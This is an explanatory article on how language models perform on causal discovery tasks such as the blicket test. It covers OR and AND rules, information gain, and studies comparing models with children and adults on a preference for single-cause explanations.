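# How causal reasoning in language models changes with model size and task complexity

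## What causal reasoning tests measure, and what "larger" means

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, such as which of several switches turns on a light, or whether a patient who took a drug would have recovered without it. Psychologists have tested it in children and adults for decades. More recently, researchers have given versions of these tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text from very large collections of human writing. Many models do badly on particular kinds of causal rule, and their accuracy tends to fall as the number of possible causes grows. It is hard to say whether larger models lose these weaknesses, partly because "causal reasoning" covers several abilities and "larger" can refer to several properties of a model.

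### Recalling a cause and discovering one

A model can answer "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" from memory because its training text contains the answer many times. *CausaLab* (2026), a simulated laboratory for testing language models, gives the example of a crystal whose resonance frequency (the rate at which it naturally vibrates) may depend on its temperature. A model might have read that it does, but if nobody has written the answer down, it has to heat the crystal and measure the frequency. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between level-1 causal reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or from the text it is given, and level-2, which deduces causal knowledge that may be new.

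Discovery involves both choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results, and how well people draw those conclusions can depend on whether they chose the experiments themselves. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults a machine and four objects and asked which objects switched it on. Some participants chose their own tests. Each of the others watched one chooser's tests and results, so both had the same evidence. On the harder of two hidden rules, 69% of the choosers named exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers.

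A language model that experiments freely can therefore reach a wrong answer in at least two ways. It can run uninformative tests, or it can misread the results of good ones. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated these by also giving several models the same test records and asking only for the conclusion.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

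A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, which has seven variables and six arrows. The gas connection and the knob determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame and whether there is meat on the grill determine how well the meat cooks.

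The graph leaves out how much each cause matters. A structural causal model adds that: it is a causal graph together with an equation that fixes each variable from its direct causes and outside influences. If the knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and 1 and 0 stand for yes and no, the grill's equations are

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

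The other four variables get their values from outside the model. If the gas is connected, the knob is set to 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and a value of 3 for the meat, which means well done.

An intervention sets or shifts a variable from outside to see what changes. In the simplest case, it overrides the variable's own equation and leaves the others unchanged. In the encyclopedia's example, someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, which sets the flame to 1 regardless of the gas level. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because the effects of an intervention travel only forwards along the arrows.

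By contrast, someone who only sees a low flame on a normally working grill can infer that the knob is on low, while the person with the kerosene can't infer anything about the knob. This difference is why experiments can settle questions that observation leaves open. In a record of past barbecues, the knob setting and the flame rise and fall together, so the record alone doesn't show which one causes the other. An experiment can, because turning the knob changes the flame but lighting kerosene doesn't move the knob.

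### The blicket test

To test whether someone can discover causes rather than recall them, researchers need a causal system that nobody has read about. For *Detecting blickets* (2000), the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel built a machine they called a "blicket detector". Some objects made it play music and light up when someone put them on top, and others did nothing. Children aged two to four saw that an object called a "blicket" set it off, watched the experimenters try other objects, and then said which of those were also blickets. Even the youngest sometimes classified objects by their effect on the machine rather than by colour or shape. The children rarely classified an object by its association with the machine's lighting up if the object didn't cause it.

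In a blicket test, one places objects on a machine to find out which of them, called blickets, switch it on, and by what rule. Two rules are the most common in the literature. Under the OR (disjunctive) rule, any one blicket switches the machine on. Under the AND (conjunctive) rule, the machine switches on only when all the blickets are on it. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues give everyday examples of both in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*. Either an intruder or the wind can set off a burglar alarm, whereas a microwave runs only if it is plugged in and someone presses the button. The grill's flame also follows the AND rule, because it needs both gas and a spark.

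The two rules share a causal graph, in which each blicket has an arrow to the machine and no other object does. They differ only in the machine's equation. Jiang and Lucas (2024), in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, distinguish causal structure (which things are causes) from functional form (how the causes combine). Someone facing the machine has to work out both at once, and a wrong assumption about how the causes combine can lead to a wrong answer about which objects are causes.

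In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues adapted the test for machine learning systems and described it in words to two early language models, GPT-3 and PaLM. GX-Chen and colleagues later built a text game in which the model reads that it is in a room with a machine and some objects. The model types commands that move one object at a time, and after each command it reads whether the light is on. It then answers whether each object is a blicket.

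Studies score answers in different ways. All-correct accuracy is the share of trials in which every object is classified correctly, and full-hypothesis accuracy is the share in which both the set of blickets and the rule are correct. Samiei and colleagues report full-hypothesis accuracy. They also renamed the blickets "nexioms" in case participants had seen the original term before.

### Three objects, step by step

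*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven possibilities for the three objects A, B and C, given that at least one is a blicket and the rule is either OR or AND. Seven have an OR rule, with A, B, C, AB, AC, BC or ABC as the blickets. Four have an AND rule, with AB, AC, BC or ABC as the blickets.

GX-Chen and colleagues show a complete game with three objects, in which B and C are the blickets and the rule is AND. The first five moves are enough to solve the game.

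| Move | On the machine | Light | Hypotheses ruled out | Left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put A on | A | off | OR with A, AB, AC, ABC | 7 | 0.65 bits |
| Put B on | A, B | off | OR with B, BC; AND with AB | 4 | 0.81 bits |
| Put C on | A, B, C | on | none | 4 | 0 bits |
| Take A off | B, C | on | AND with AC, ABC | 2 | 1 bit |
| Take B off | C | off | OR with C | 1 | 1 bit |

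After the fourth move, two explanations fit the results equally well: C alone is the blicket, or B and C work together. A player who assumes that one blicket is enough will stop here and wrongly answer that B is not a blicket. One more move, testing C by itself, would reveal the mistake.

The last column of the table shows information gain, which is how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the hypothesis, measured in bits. It equals the entropy before the observation minus the entropy after it, where entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of all the hypotheses. If all the surviving hypotheses are equally likely, this reduces to log₂(number before / number after). The first move cuts eleven hypotheses to seven, so it gains log₂(11/7), or about 0.65 bits. Halving the list gains exactly one bit. The five moves together gain log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, which is the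 maximum possible, so the next five moves in the recorded game could not add any information.

A player choosing a move doesn't yet know the result, so they have to use expected information gain, which is the average gain over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For the first move, there is a 4 in 11 chance that the light comes on (a gain of 1.46 bits) and a 7 in 11 chance that it stays off (0.65 bits), so the expected gain is about 0.95 bits. The expected gain from a test with two possible results can't exceed one bit.

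Whether a test is useful also depends on what the player already believes about the rule. Jiang and Lucas point out that trying objects one at a time is informative for someone who expects an OR rule but useless for someone who expects a rule that requires two or more causes, because under such a rule a single object never does anything.

The third move gained no information, because a fully loaded machine lights up under all eleven hypotheses. No better move was available, because with A and B on the machine and only one object allowed to move, every option had an expected gain of zero. The informative placements were two moves away. Kosoy and colleagues instead let children load the machine however they liked and then press a button to check. They calculate that the best strategy in that version needs 3.55 checks on average if all eleven hypotheses are equally likely, which is the minimum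 for any series of yes-or-no questions with eleven possibilities. Step counts from the two designs are therefore not comparable.

### Counting the hypotheses

The usual count of hypotheses for N objects is 2^(N+1), because there are 2^N ways to pick the blickets and two possible rules. GX-Chen and colleagues and Samiei and colleagues both give this formula, which gives 32 hypotheses for four objects and 512 for eight.

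The formula slightly overcounts. It includes the case of no blickets, once under each rule, and counts every single-blicket case twice, although "any blicket" and "all the blickets" mean the same thing when there is only one. Leaving out the no-blicket case and counting each single-blicket case once gives 2(2^N − 1) − N, which is 11 for three objects (matching the list above), 26 for four and 502 for eight. In bits the correction is small, from 5 to 4.70 for four objects and from 9 to 8.97 for eight.

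Judging whether a model is biased towards OR requires knowing what share of the possible hypotheses are OR rules. They make up 7 of the 11 distinct hypotheses for three objects, 15 of the 26 for four, and 255 of the 502 for eight. A reasoner with no preference between individual hypotheses would therefore start out 64% confident in OR with three objects and 51% confident with eight, so a mild leaning towards OR with three objects isn't necessarily an error.

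Definitions of AND also differ. For Kosoy and colleagues, the machine needs at least two blickets to activate, while for GX-Chen and colleagues it needs all of them. The definitions agree when there are exactly two blickets, as in both groups' main games, but not when there are three.

Either way, the experimenter chooses which rules to count. A machine with three objects has eight possible loadings, so it could follow any of 2^8 = 256 fixed rules, but only 11 of these are OR or AND rules. GX-Chen and colleagues told their models only that blickets turn the machine on "following some hidden rule", and Samiei and colleagues told their human participants about the two rules only after the testing was over. A player who uses moves to test some third kind of rule looks inefficient by this measure, but may just be considering possibilities that the experimenter didn't count.

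### What "larger" can refer to

In the plainest sense, a model's size is its number of parameters. But people also use "scale" to mean the amount of training (text, computation, and later practice on problems with known answers), the length of the model's thinking before it answers, or the model's generation, as when a 2025 model outperforms one from 2023. A new generation usually changes several of these at once.

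Thinking is the easiest to isolate, because some models have a switch for it. In thinking mode, a model writes a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this switch in a game about guessing number rules. It tested Qwen3, a family of models with published parameters, at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each with thinking on and off. The smallest model wrote about 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn with thinking off and about 1,090 with it on, using the same parameters. This design can separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more thinking, although the developer may have trained the three sizes somewhat differently.

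That is seldom possible with commercial models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the parameter count, the amount of training computation and the make-up of the training data. OpenAI and Google have disclosed similarly little about the later commercial models used in these tests, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Outsiders know a model's name and release date, and can often measure how much text it produces. GX-Chen and colleagues included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to compare sizes, but readers can tell from the names only which model is larger, not by how much or whether the two were trained alike.

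Their other pair has the opposite problem. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3 is not, but DeepSeek built both on the same base model, and they have the same number of parameters. If R1 does better than V3, the cause must be further training or longer thinking, not size.

### What makes a causal task more complex

The obvious way to make a causal reasoning task larger is to add candidate causes. GX-Chen and colleagues went from four objects to eight and kept the number of blickets at two, so only the number of candidates changed. In the blicket test, every possible arrow runs from an object to the machine. In a system like *CausaLab*'s, where the hidden model may also link a crystal's properties to each other, the number of possible graphs grows much faster.

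The number of true causes also matters, and its effect depends on the rule. Eight objects can be placed on the machine in 256 combinations. If two of the objects are blickets, 192 combinations light the machine under OR and 64 under AND. With four blickets, the figures are 240 and 16. Extra blickets make an OR machine light up almost always and an AND machine almost never, so a random combination is less informative under either rule. Besides OR and AND, Jiang and Lucas include a rule under which the effect needs at least three causes.

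They also vary noise, meaning how reliably the causes produce the effect. All the eliminations in the table above depend on the machine never misfiring. Suppose it fails to light one time in five when it should. If the light stays dark with A on the machine, the four OR hypotheses that include A are no longer ruled out. Their combined probability falls from 36% to about 10%, and the information gain of the move drops from 0.65 bits to 0.26.

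Repeating a test is useful only if the machine is noisy. The children whom Kosoy and colleagues observed often tried the same combination more than once, and about two thirds of them placed the same objects on the machine in a different order. Their machine was reliable and the order made no difference, but nobody had told them this.

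## The view that models inherit a causal bias from human text

Adults often assume that one cause is enough to produce an effect. If a machine lights up only when two particular objects are on it together, many adults who watch a demonstration conclude that one of the objects can light it alone. GX-Chen and colleagues found a similar "disjunctive bias" in language models, which tend to assume an OR rule (either cause is enough) even when the evidence supports an AND rule (both are needed) equally well or better. They propose that models learn adult habits of reasoning from their training text, most of which adults wrote. If that is right, there is no obvious reason to expect a larger model trained on more of the same text to lose the bias.

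### The gap between OR and AND

GX-Chen and colleagues allowed each model up to 32 actions in their four-object and eight-object games, which always had two blickets. A model could stop early. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, QwQ (a medium-sized reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team), and the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3.

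The team varied the prompts because wording can affect how a model plays. In the simplest version, they asked only for the next command. For models without built-in reasoning, they also tried asking for a brief plan before each action (ReAct), a plan plus a critique of it (Reflexion), or every intermediate step in writing (chain of thought).

They also described the game in three ways. In the first, they told the model only that blickets make the machine turn on. In the second, they added that blickets have "blicketness" inside them, a phrase that Lucas and colleagues had used with children to hint that it might take two blickets to reach some critical amount. In the third, they also defined a blicket mathematically, as an object whose position is statistically related to the state of the machine. That definition clearly covers an object that works only in combination, so it left less room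 for interpreting a blicket as something that must work alone.

For comparison, the team wrote two simple programs to play the same game. The "oracle" calculated the expected information gain of every available move and took the one with the highest. The random player moved objects at random and guessed the answers.

All the models struggled when the number of objects rose from four to eight, and they did consistently worse under AND than under OR. They did worst with eight objects and an AND rule. These results use each model's best combination of prompt and description, so poor wording can't explain them. The oracle made no mistakes under either rule.

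GX-Chen and colleagues examined what correlated with success in the eight-object games, treating each combination of model, prompt and rule as one data point. The total information gain from a model's moves had a rank correlation of 0.76 with its all-correct accuracy (1 would mean that both measures ranked the data points identically). The number of different placements the model tried had a much weaker correlation with accuracy, at 0.33. Models that took more actions tended to do worse (−0.35), as did models that wrote more before answering (−0.30).

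The correlation of 0.76 probably overstates how much skilful exploration matters. The data points include both rules, and the models had lower information gain and lower accuracy under AND. That alone would produce a positive correlation, even if better exploration didn't improve accuracy among games with the same rule.

### Whether AND is harder in itself

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that AND machines are no harder to work out than OR machines, because the oracle solved both kinds every time. It needed slightly fewer moves on average under AND (12.7) than under OR (14.6). If AND machines were harder, that could explain the gap between OR and AND without any bias.

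There is also a mathematical argument that the rules are equally hard. By De Morgan's law, "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false. So an OR machine is dark exactly when all the blickets are off it, while an AND machine is lit exactly when all the blickets are on it. Swapping "on the machine" with "off the machine" and "lit" with "dark" turns each rule into the other.

This means every test of an OR machine has a mirror image for an AND machine. For example, the mirror image of testing A alone is testing everything except A. If A alone lights the machine, A is a blicket, and the rule is OR unless A is the only blicket. If everything except A doesn't light the machine, A is again a blicket, and the rule is AND unless A is the only one. Someone who can choose any test can therefore solve AND machines by mirroring a good strategy for OR machines, using the same number of tests.

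The models could move only one object at a time, though, which limited the tests they could run. Each object started on the machine with a probability of 0.1. With two blickets, there is a 19% chance that at least one starts on the machine, which is enough to light it under the OR rule. The AND rule requires both, and the chance of that is 1%. The two rules would have been equally hard from the start only if AND games had begun with most objects on the machine.

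Samiei and colleagues offer a related reason why AND takes more tests. Under OR, a single object that lights the machine is shown to be a cause in one test. Under AND, if A and B light the machine together, the cause could still be A alone, B alone or the pair. This applies to someone who starts with an empty machine and adds objects, and the reverse holds for someone who starts with a full machine and removes them. People in their experiment could choose any objects for each test but still ran more tests under AND, perhaps because starting with one or two objects comes more naturally.

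The random player's results show how much the starting position matters. This player has no beliefs about machines, so it can't have a disjunctive bias, but in the eight-object games it still eliminated more of the wrong hypotheses under OR (94.4% on average) than under AND (87.7%). On the usual count of 512 hypotheses, that leaves about 30 under OR and 64 under AND. With four objects, the difference almost disappeared (96.8% and 96.4%).

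GX-Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the random player's progress from each model's, then dividing by the progress the random player had left to make. A score of 1 means the model found the only possible answer, 0 means it did as well as the random player, and a negative score means it did worse.

| Player (8 objects) | Eliminated, OR | Eliminated, AND | Relative to random, OR | Relative to random, AND |
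|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.976 | 0.935 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.956 | 0.875 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Random | 0.944 | 0.877 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.812 | 0.798 | −2.34 | −0.65 |

GPT-4o still has a large gap after the correction. It finished OR games with an average of about 1.5 hypotheses left and AND games with about 40. For DeepSeek-V3 the corrected gap is small, and its results varied a lot from game to game (standard deviations of 1.6 for OR and 1.1 for AND). GPT-4o-mini did worse than random under both rules, and its corrected score is better for AND than for OR. GX-Chen and colleagues claim only that the gap remains for the best-performing models, which is fair. The exploration results are therefore decent evidence of a bias in GPT-4o but weak evidence of one in the others.

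The AND games were not too hard, however. A player can start with an empty machine and add objects one at a time until the light comes on. The last object added must be a blicket. The player then takes the others off one at a time, putting back any object whose removal turns the light off. Under AND, the objects left on the machine are the blickets. With eight objects and two blickets, this takes at most 16 moves, half the number the models had.

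### The same evidence for every model

The starting position affects which evidence a player collects, but it shouldn't matter much when every model gets the same evidence. The second half of the experiment is therefore more informative about bias. GX-Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 the same records of eight-object games and asked only for the answers. The records came from games played by GPT-4o, the oracle, the random player and a program that tended to move whichever objects it had moved least.

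The oracle's records are the most useful, because each one rules out every hypothesis except the true one. On AND machines, all four models answered more accurately with the oracle's records than with GPT-4o's, so poor experiments were part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR.

DeepSeek-R1 was hardly better than random at exploring, but it could draw the right conclusions when someone else had done the experiments well. Its low scores in the full game must therefore have come mostly from its choice of experiments. GPT-4o explored better than any other model but drew worse conclusions than DeepSeek-R1.

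GPT-4o's mistakes with the oracle's records also can't come only from expecting an OR rule. Even a player who starts out 99% confident that the rule is OR has to conclude that it is AND if the record rules out every OR hypothesis and they read it correctly. To get the answer wrong, a model has to misread the record or fail to apply part of it.

One of the published transcripts shows how this can happen. The machine followed an AND rule, and objects 2 and 5 were the blickets. GPT-4o wrote that the light had been on when object 2 was on the machine alone, which was false, and concluded that object 5 wasn't a blicket. The mistake led it to treat an AND machine as an OR machine, but one transcript isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4o's misreadings usually favor an OR rule.

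A transcript from DeepSeek-R1 looks more like a pure case of the bias. The machine again followed the AND rule, and objects 5 and 7 were the blickets. By the model's own account, object 0 was on the machine at the start, and the player then added objects 1 to 7 in order. The light came on only with object 7, went off when the player removed it, and came back on when the player returned it. DeepSeek-R1 suggested that the machine needed only one blicket, object 7, and answered that object 5 wasn't a blicket.

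Those moves leave 128 hypotheses. In one of them, object 7 works alone. In the other 127, object 7 works together with some combination of the other seven objects, under an AND rule. Object 5 is a blicket in exactly half of the 128, so the moves that DeepSeek-R1 described don't settle the question either way. It picked the only hypothesis in which a single cause is enough. (The written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer, and GX-Chen and colleagues warn against relying on it too heavily.)

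### Adults and four-year-olds

Models can inherit the bias from human text only if people have it, and the best evidence that they do is an experiment by Lucas and colleagues. Children aged about four or five and university students first watched an experimenter demonstrate a machine that clearly followed either an OR rule or an AND rule. The experimenter then tested three new objects, D, E and F, on the same machine. D alone did not light the machine in three attempts, and neither did E alone. The machine lit up for D and F together, then for all three objects, and then for D and F again.

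Only two of the eleven OR and AND hypotheses for three objects fit these results. Either F is the only blicket and the rule is OR, or D and F are both blickets and the rule is AND. So whether someone calls D a blicket shows which rule they think the machine follows. Someone who had seen no demonstration and gave both hypotheses equal weight would call D a blicket half the time.

After watching an AND machine, 92% of the children and 25% of the adults called D a blicket. After watching an OR machine, 32% of the children and 11% of the adults did. In another group of children, who saw no demonstration, 42% called D a blicket, which is not far from half. The children may have leaned slightly towards OR initially, but a few demonstrations changed their minds.

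Lucas and colleagues also asked which objects people would use to turn the machine on, because adults might have understood the rule but not used the word "blicket" for an object that couldn't turn the machine on alone. After the AND demonstration, 21 of 25 children chose more than one object, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. The researchers then replaced the machine with a toy bear that sneezed near certain flowers, in case adults have special expectations about electrical devices. None of the 27 adults in that version identified the flower corresponding to D as a cause.

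In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) reused the earlier results for four-year-olds and adults and tested three age groups in between with the same method. After the AND demonstration, 56% of six- and seven-year-olds called D a blicket, as did 60% of nine- to eleven-year-olds and 28% of twelve- to fourteen-year-olds. The preference for OR seems to grow with age in steps, with the share calling D a blicket dropping around the start of school and again in early adolescence.

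Both groups of researchers explain this in terms of prior beliefs, meaning how likely a person thinks each hypothesis is before seeing the evidence. A child's prior is fairly flat, so that many hypotheses have similar probabilities. With experience the prior becomes more peaked, and a few familiar hypotheses take most of the probability. Lucas and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the answers, in which the probability that the machine lights up with n blickets on it is

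1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

Here b is the value of n above which the machine is more likely than not to light up, and g is how sharply the probability rises around that threshold. The adults' answers fitted a prior with an average threshold of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, under which one blicket is almost certainly enough. The children's answers fitted a prior with an average of 1.2 and a variance of 1.9, under which it is quite plausible that a machine needs only one blicket and also that it needs two or more. The answers could also mean that children and adults have the same priors but children are more willing to try out unlikely ideas.

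GX-Chen and colleagues turned the demonstrations into text and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4o, both DeepSeek models and smaller ones such as Phi-4 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Most of the models leaned towards OR even after the AND demonstration, as the adults had. This is the most direct evidence that models resemble adults, but it relies on a single yes-or-no question. A model that used only the fact that D did nothing on its own would give the same answer as a typical adult. The models also didn't have to choose objects to turn the machine on, which the original study used to address the problem of what "blicket" means.

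The adults whom the models resemble were also watching someone else's tests. Samiei and colleagues later found that adults who choose their own tests are much better at AND.

GX-Chen and colleagues also found that models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner under the OR rule than under the AND rule, and took this as a sign that the bias affects how models explore. They contrasted the models with children whom Kosoy and colleagues had watched playing freely with a virtual machine. Under both rules, those children checked the machine about 12.4 times on average and tried about 4.6 different combinations.

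The children's averages combine two groups with different results. Children who had first seen one machine of each kind checked more often under OR (15.4 times) than under AND (12.7). Those who had seen only ambiguous demonstrations checked less often under OR (9.0) than under AND (12.2), as the models did. Both differences may be due to chance, because each condition had about 20 children and they varied a lot, but it's hard to be confident that children explore both kinds of machine equally.

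Stopping sooner under OR isn't necessarily a sign of bias. If the machine starts mostly empty, an unbiased player with an ordinary strategy will often solve an OR machine sooner, and it makes sense to stop once the answer is clear.

### More reasoning effort

GX-Chen and colleagues tested whether more thinking helps models test for an AND rule, using o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. In eight-object AND games, the models eliminated hypotheses more slowly on the higher settings than on the lower ones. This is evidence against the explanation that models know how to test for an AND rule but don't think for long enough.

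The researchers suggest two possible reasons, which the experiment can't distinguish. The first is that reasoning amplifies an existing preference for OR. This would fit the inheritance view well, because a model that starts from a skewed prior could use the extra reasoning to elaborate the hypothesis it already favours. The second is that OpenAI trained these models so heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, that they became worse at open-ended exploration. In that case the result would be unrelated to human text.

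It also applies only to choosing experiments. DeepSeek-R1, which also writes long chains of reasoning, was the best of the four models at drawing conclusions from the oracle's records. Longer reasoning may therefore lead a model to choose worse experiments but draw better conclusions from the results.

### Flattening the prior

If the trouble is a skewed prior, making the prior flatter should help. Retraining a model to do this would be difficult, so GX-Chen and colleagues did it while the model was playing, by making it work from an explicit list of hypotheses. They tried the method with eight objects, in these steps:

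1. The model writes a set of hypotheses as short Python programs. Each program takes the positions of the objects and returns whether the light should be on. One might return "on" if object 1 or object 2 is on the machine, and another only if objects 0 and 7 both are.
2. The procedure rejects duplicates and gives each remaining hypothesis the same weight.
3. A computer runs every program on all the observations so far and removes any program that gets one wrong.
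4. The model reads the list of surviving hypotheses and chooses an action that should disprove some of them.
5. After the result, the procedure removes the programs that failed to predict it. If none are left, the model writes new ones, with instructions not to repeat those already eliminated.

At the end, the model answers the questions about the objects with the surviving and eliminated hypotheses in front of it.

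Equal weights should help because a player with a strong preference for OR will see little point in a test that could prove them wrong, even if they are perfectly rational given their beliefs. For example, a player may have to decide whether C works alone or only together with B, and be able to test C by itself. If the player gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, the expected information gain from that test is one bit. If the player is already 90% sure that C works alone, the expected gain is only 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits.

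Rejecting duplicates flattens the prior. A strongly biased model might propose the same hypothesis nine times out of ten, but that hypothesis appears on the list only once, with the same weight as one the model would rarely propose. The entropy of the list rises with every new hypothesis, from 4 bits for a list of 16 to about 6.6 bits for a list of 96.

GX-Chen and colleagues tried the method with lists that started with 16, 32, 64 and 96 hypotheses. With longer lists, GPT-4o explored better and answered more accurately. Its accuracy no longer fell when the rule changed from OR to AND. It had explored OR machines less than AND machines, and that difference also shrank.

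It's less clear that the method worked by flattening the prior. Giving every hypothesis on a list the same weight doesn't ensure that OR and AND get equal weight overall. If a model proposes fifteen OR hypotheses and one AND hypothesis, OR still gets 94% of the weight. With eight objects there are 255 different OR hypotheses, so a model could fill a list of 96 with different OR hypotheses and include no AND hypotheses.

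The prompt probably prevented this. It asked for variety in both the blickets and the rules, and it instructed the model to consider only hypotheses in which either one blicket or all of the blickets must be on the machine. This revealed the two possible rules, which the model wasn't given in the ordinary game. A person who struggled with an AND machine might also do much better after hearing that all the blickets might be necessary.

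The method also has a computer check each hypothesis against the observations, so the model can no longer cause an error by getting an observation wrong, such as what happened when object 2 was on the machine alone. The improvement could come from the equal weights, the hint about the rules, the automatic checking or some combination. One could test this by giving the ordinary model the hint without the list, or by keeping the list and having the model check the hypotheses itself.

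### Whether the bias comes from training text

The evidence that these models prefer OR is reasonably good, though stronger for GPT-4o than for most of the others. GX-Chen and colleagues call the claim that this preference comes from human text speculation, and leave the search for a causal link to future work. They didn't compare models trained on different text, or measure how often training text describes causes that work alone and causes that work together.

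*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) provides some indirect support. It investigates which stage of training gives language models other human-like biases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. In fine-tuning, which is much shorter, it learns from examples of instructions and good responses. The researchers fine-tuned two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases in each model.

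Models that started from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data. A check with two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, gave the same result. So pretraining matters more than fine-tuning for these biases, as one would expect if models absorb them from the bulk of human writing.

But the disjunctive bias wasn't one of the 32. The two pretrained models also differ in size and design as well as in the text they learned from, so an effect of pretraining may not come from the text.

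Some of the results also fit poorly with simple inheritance. Itzhak and colleagues score each bias from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the bias that people typically show and a negative score means the opposite. They tested for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the original fine-tuned version of T5 scored 0.50 but that of OLMo scored −0.32, even though both models had learned from large amounts of human text.

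Even if models do get their preference for OR from text, they could have learned it in two ways. People might reason badly about combined causes, and models might imitate what they write. Or people might accurately describe a world in which single causes are more common, and models might learn that OR is usually a good guess. Lucas and colleagues think something like the second explanation is plausible for human adults, whose experience would make them quick to understand ordinary systems and slow to understand unusual ones. In that case, adults and models would share the preference because they had learned the same fact, not because models had inherited a human error.

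Researchers could test both possibilities by training otherwise identical models on text with different proportions of OR and AND explanations, then giving them the blicket test. If the proportions made no difference, that result would undermine the inheritance view. Its proponents already have to explain why GPT-5, which also learned from human text, solved nearly all of its AND machines when Samiei and colleagues tested it with four objects.

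## The view that stronger models outgrow the bias

GPT-5's success with AND machines fits a second view, that the preference for OR is a weakness of particular models and better ones lose it. If so, the performance gap between OR and AND machines should close as models improve, even though they all learn from human text. Evidence for this comes from newer models' results on the blicket test and from a different kind of causal judgement in which people make well-known mistakes.

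Researchers were optimistic about causal reasoning in language models well before GPT-5. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models: Opening a New Frontier for Causality* (2023), by Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than existing algorithms on several causal benchmarks, though they also failed in ways that were hard to predict. In one benchmark, a model read the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and said which one causes the other. A model can often answer such a question from memory, so a high score doesn't show that it could work out the rule of an unfamiliar machine.

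### Six models and four objects

Samiei and colleagues gave six language models the same four-object task as their human participants. In each game, a model added or removed objects and tested combinations on the machine until it chose to stop. It then identified the blickets and the rule, AND or OR. Two of the four objects were always blickets, and each model played each of the six possible pairs four times under each rule, for 24 games per rule. The adults in the table below are the 102 who chose their own tests, half under each rule. A game counts as solved only if both the objects and the rule are correct.

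| Player | AND solved | OR solved | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 38 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 67 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 50 |
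| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 42 |

Every player did worse under AND, but GPT-5's difference was only two games, which could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini's eight-game difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

The gap between OR and AND machines doesn't shrink steadily as models get stronger. DeepSeek-chat failed at most machines of both kinds, while DeepSeek-reasoner had the largest gap of all, solving every OR machine but only a third of the AND machines. We would expect this pattern if AND were harder for every model by a similar margin. The gap is small for a model that fails or solves nearly everything, and large for a middling model that has mastered only the easier rule.

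GPT-5 may still have a preference for OR that four objects are too few to reveal. The adults' odds of solving a machine were 16 to 1 under OR (48 successes and 3 failures) and 2 to 1 under AND, an eightfold difference. GPT-5's odds under AND were 11 to 1. If its odds were also eight times higher under OR, they would be 88 to 1, and it would have about a 76% chance of winning all 24 OR games, as it did. The results are therefore compatible with GPT-5 having no preference for OR or one as strong as the adults'. A harder game would distinguish these possibilities, but standard blicket tasks are becoming too easy to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a perfect score on one set of them.

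The 24 games also contain less information than 24 independent trials would. The six pairs differ only in how the objects are numbered. The researchers also ran the models at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so the four games with each pair may have been nearly identical.

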